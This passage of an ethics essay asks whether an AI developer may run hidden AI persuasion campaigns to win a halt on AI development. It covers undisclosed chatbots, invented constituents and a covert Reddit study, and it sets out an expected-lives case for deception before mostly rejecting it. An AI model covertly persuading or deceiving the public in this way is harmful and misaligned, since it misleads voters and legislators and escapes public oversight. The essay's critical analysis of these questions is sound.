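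But a mistake by a legislator does more harm. A misled committee chair may decide whether a bill goes any further, whereas one misled voter rarely changes the result of a national election. The chair also decides on behalf of people who never heard the conversation, so it isn't enough that she feels better informed afterwards. Those people have a claim to know what persuaded her.

Voters and legislators need different privacy rules. A developer should not publish a voter's conversation without his consent, since he may have talked about his health or job. A legislator's official conversations with a campaigning AI could go on a public record. The rules for tailoring arguments should differ too. An AI may reasonably tell a legislator how a halt would affect a factory in her district, but it should not use what it has learned about her children to frighten her.

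Hidden agents can mislead a legislator about her own voters. In the syndicated report in NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, says members of Congress will be more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending. That fear is healthy when the voters are real. A campaign that invented a thousand constituents would exploit it without changing any real person's opinion, and the legislator might believe she was representing her voters faithfully.

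The rules of Congress also favor campaigns against new laws. Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which means 41 of the 100 senators can stop it. A campaign for a halt would have to persuade many more legislators than a campaign against one, and also win over the House and the president. If every campaign were free to use hidden persuasion, the people trying to prevent a halt would therefore benefit more than the rescuer.

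### When the tests conflict

Improving an honest campaign on one test can make it worse on another. A full account of the evidence for and against a halt gives people better reasons, but it also contains more claims than they can check. Tailoring can help a voter see how a policy affects what she cares about, but it makes the campaign as a whole harder for the public to inspect. Publishing conversations would improve public control but take away some privacy. Disclosure weakens persuasion, which is a loss if the persuasion would have done people good.

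A judge could start with disclosure, because hidden aims make the other failures hard to find. People can't check a campaign's selection of facts for bias, or ask who controls it, if they don't know the campaign exists. The undisclosed influencer posts fail this first test, whichever side paid for them, and so do the labelled chatbot and the hidden agents. The judge can reach these verdicts without first deciding whether a halt is a good idea.

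The test of control could come next, with more weight the further the campaign reaches. It matters more than any single conversation because an outside body that can stop a campaign can also correct its errors. The tests of reasons and of resistibility could follow, and a judge can apply both by sampling conversations. The own-judgement standard would come last for a campaign like this one because it can't settle a policy meant largely to protect others, though it still rules out treating people's wishes as worthless.

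This order is open to challenge. Schmidt's argument about alien control is a reason to put control first, since a powerful company could disclose everything and still face no effective opposition. Someone who judges campaigns by their results would reject any fixed order and let a large enough benefit excuse failing any test. That would be far too lenient for most campaigns, because every campaigner expects large benefits, but the view is harder to dismiss when the benefit is preventing human extinction.

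### The objection from the stakes

Thaler and Sunstein worked out their conditions for choices about fruit, desserts and pensions. When a cafeteria director refuses to hide a nudge, some customers eat more cake, but if the developer refuses to mislead anyone and other companies go on to build something lethal, everyone dies, including children and people in countries that had no say. A rescuer can fairly ask why rules about cafeterias should decide whether the developer may mislead people to prevent those deaths.

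The case looks even stronger with numbers. Suppose a secret campaign would raise the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and a halt would lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. The campaign would then lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives in expectation, before counting anyone born later. The harm to weigh against this is that the campaign would mislead some people for 15 minutes about why a chatbot was talking to them.

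This reasoning is familiar. Most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. Governments deceive their enemies in war, and even Ivanković and Engelen would keep quiet about fake potholes that save drivers' lives. If the developer is right and secret persuasion is the only thing that would work, refusing to use it looks like putting one's own moral purity ahead of everyone's lives.

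Much of the answer is that people on the other side could use this permission too. In practice, the rule would let a developer deceive the public when it is convinced that catastrophe is coming, since nobody could apply a rule that required already knowing whether it is. Someone else may sincerely believe that a halt would let China dominate the world with AI, and could justify deception by the same calculation with different numbers. Both would then send out hidden agents, and voters would have no way to tell which danger was real.

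Even if only the side that is right has the permission, as the rescuer may reply, the developer's certainty does not help a judge who has to decide beforehand which side that is. Informed people disagree about AI, whereas anyone who understood the case of the murderer at the door would agree about what he meant to do.

The calculation also leaves out the chance of exposure. Suppose an open campaign would raise the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and hiding the aim would double that to two. But if somebody exposes the secret campaign, the scandal instead lowers the chance of a halt by five points. If the probability of exposure is *q*, the secret campaign's expected gain is 2(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 2 − 7*q* points. That is better than the open campaign's one point only if *q* is below one in seven, or about 14 percent.

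These figures are invented, and changes in attitudes don't lead so predictably to changes in law. But they show that secrecy can be a poor choice even for someone who cares only about results. On Reddit, 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers tried to launch were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. A more capable AI might avoid this. A developer whose system could mislead a whole country without anyone noticing would be safer from scandal, but it would also have the kind of uncontrolled power that its campaign is meant to protect people from.

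The claim that nothing else would work needs its own evidence. The Zurich researchers also said that secrecy was necessary, though other teams have measured AI persuasion with paid volunteers. Open campaigning on AI has had some success. Candidates who favour stricter oversight have won seats, and voters are already worried. A rescuer can fairly answer that voters worry mostly about things other than extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its possible concerns about AI. That is a reason to argue harder in public, but it doesn't show that public argument can't succeed in time.

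### What nudge ethics can and cannot answer

Under nudge ethics, a hidden campaign is not a nudge, even if the developer means it as a rescue. It isn't easy to resist in the way that matters, it doesn't rely on people's own judgement, and its operator won't defend it openly while it is running. So the developer can't defend the campaign as something mild, like a pension default, and has to defend it as a deception of the public in an emergency.

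Thaler and Sunstein's conditions can't settle whether such a deception could ever be right. They were never meant to determine how many lives would outweigh a wrong done to millions of listeners. If the developer somehow knew that catastrophe was certain, that secret persuasion would prevent it and that no open method could, many moral theories would permit the campaign. The developer could at most use the conditions to identify the wrong it was doing. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, made a similar point about research to The Washington Post. She accepted that high social value can sometimes justify deception, but called informed consent a cornerstone because it supports respect for persons.

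Bok's idea of consenting to a type of secret seems to offer little help here. A legislature could decide in advance when an emergency would permit covert persuasion and who would supervise it. But a legislature worried enough to authorise a secret campaign could vote for the halt instead, and the developer wants the secret campaign because legislators are not yet convinced.

A developer that went ahead anyway could at least prepare to answer for it by lodging its instructions and conversations with a court beforehand, setting a date for publishing them, and naming the people responsible. The Zurich researchers told the moderators what they had done but asked to remain anonymous. Accepting the blame later would not undo a decision that voters had made under false pretences. Voters could still repeal the law, but they would be unsure which of the people they were hearing from were real.
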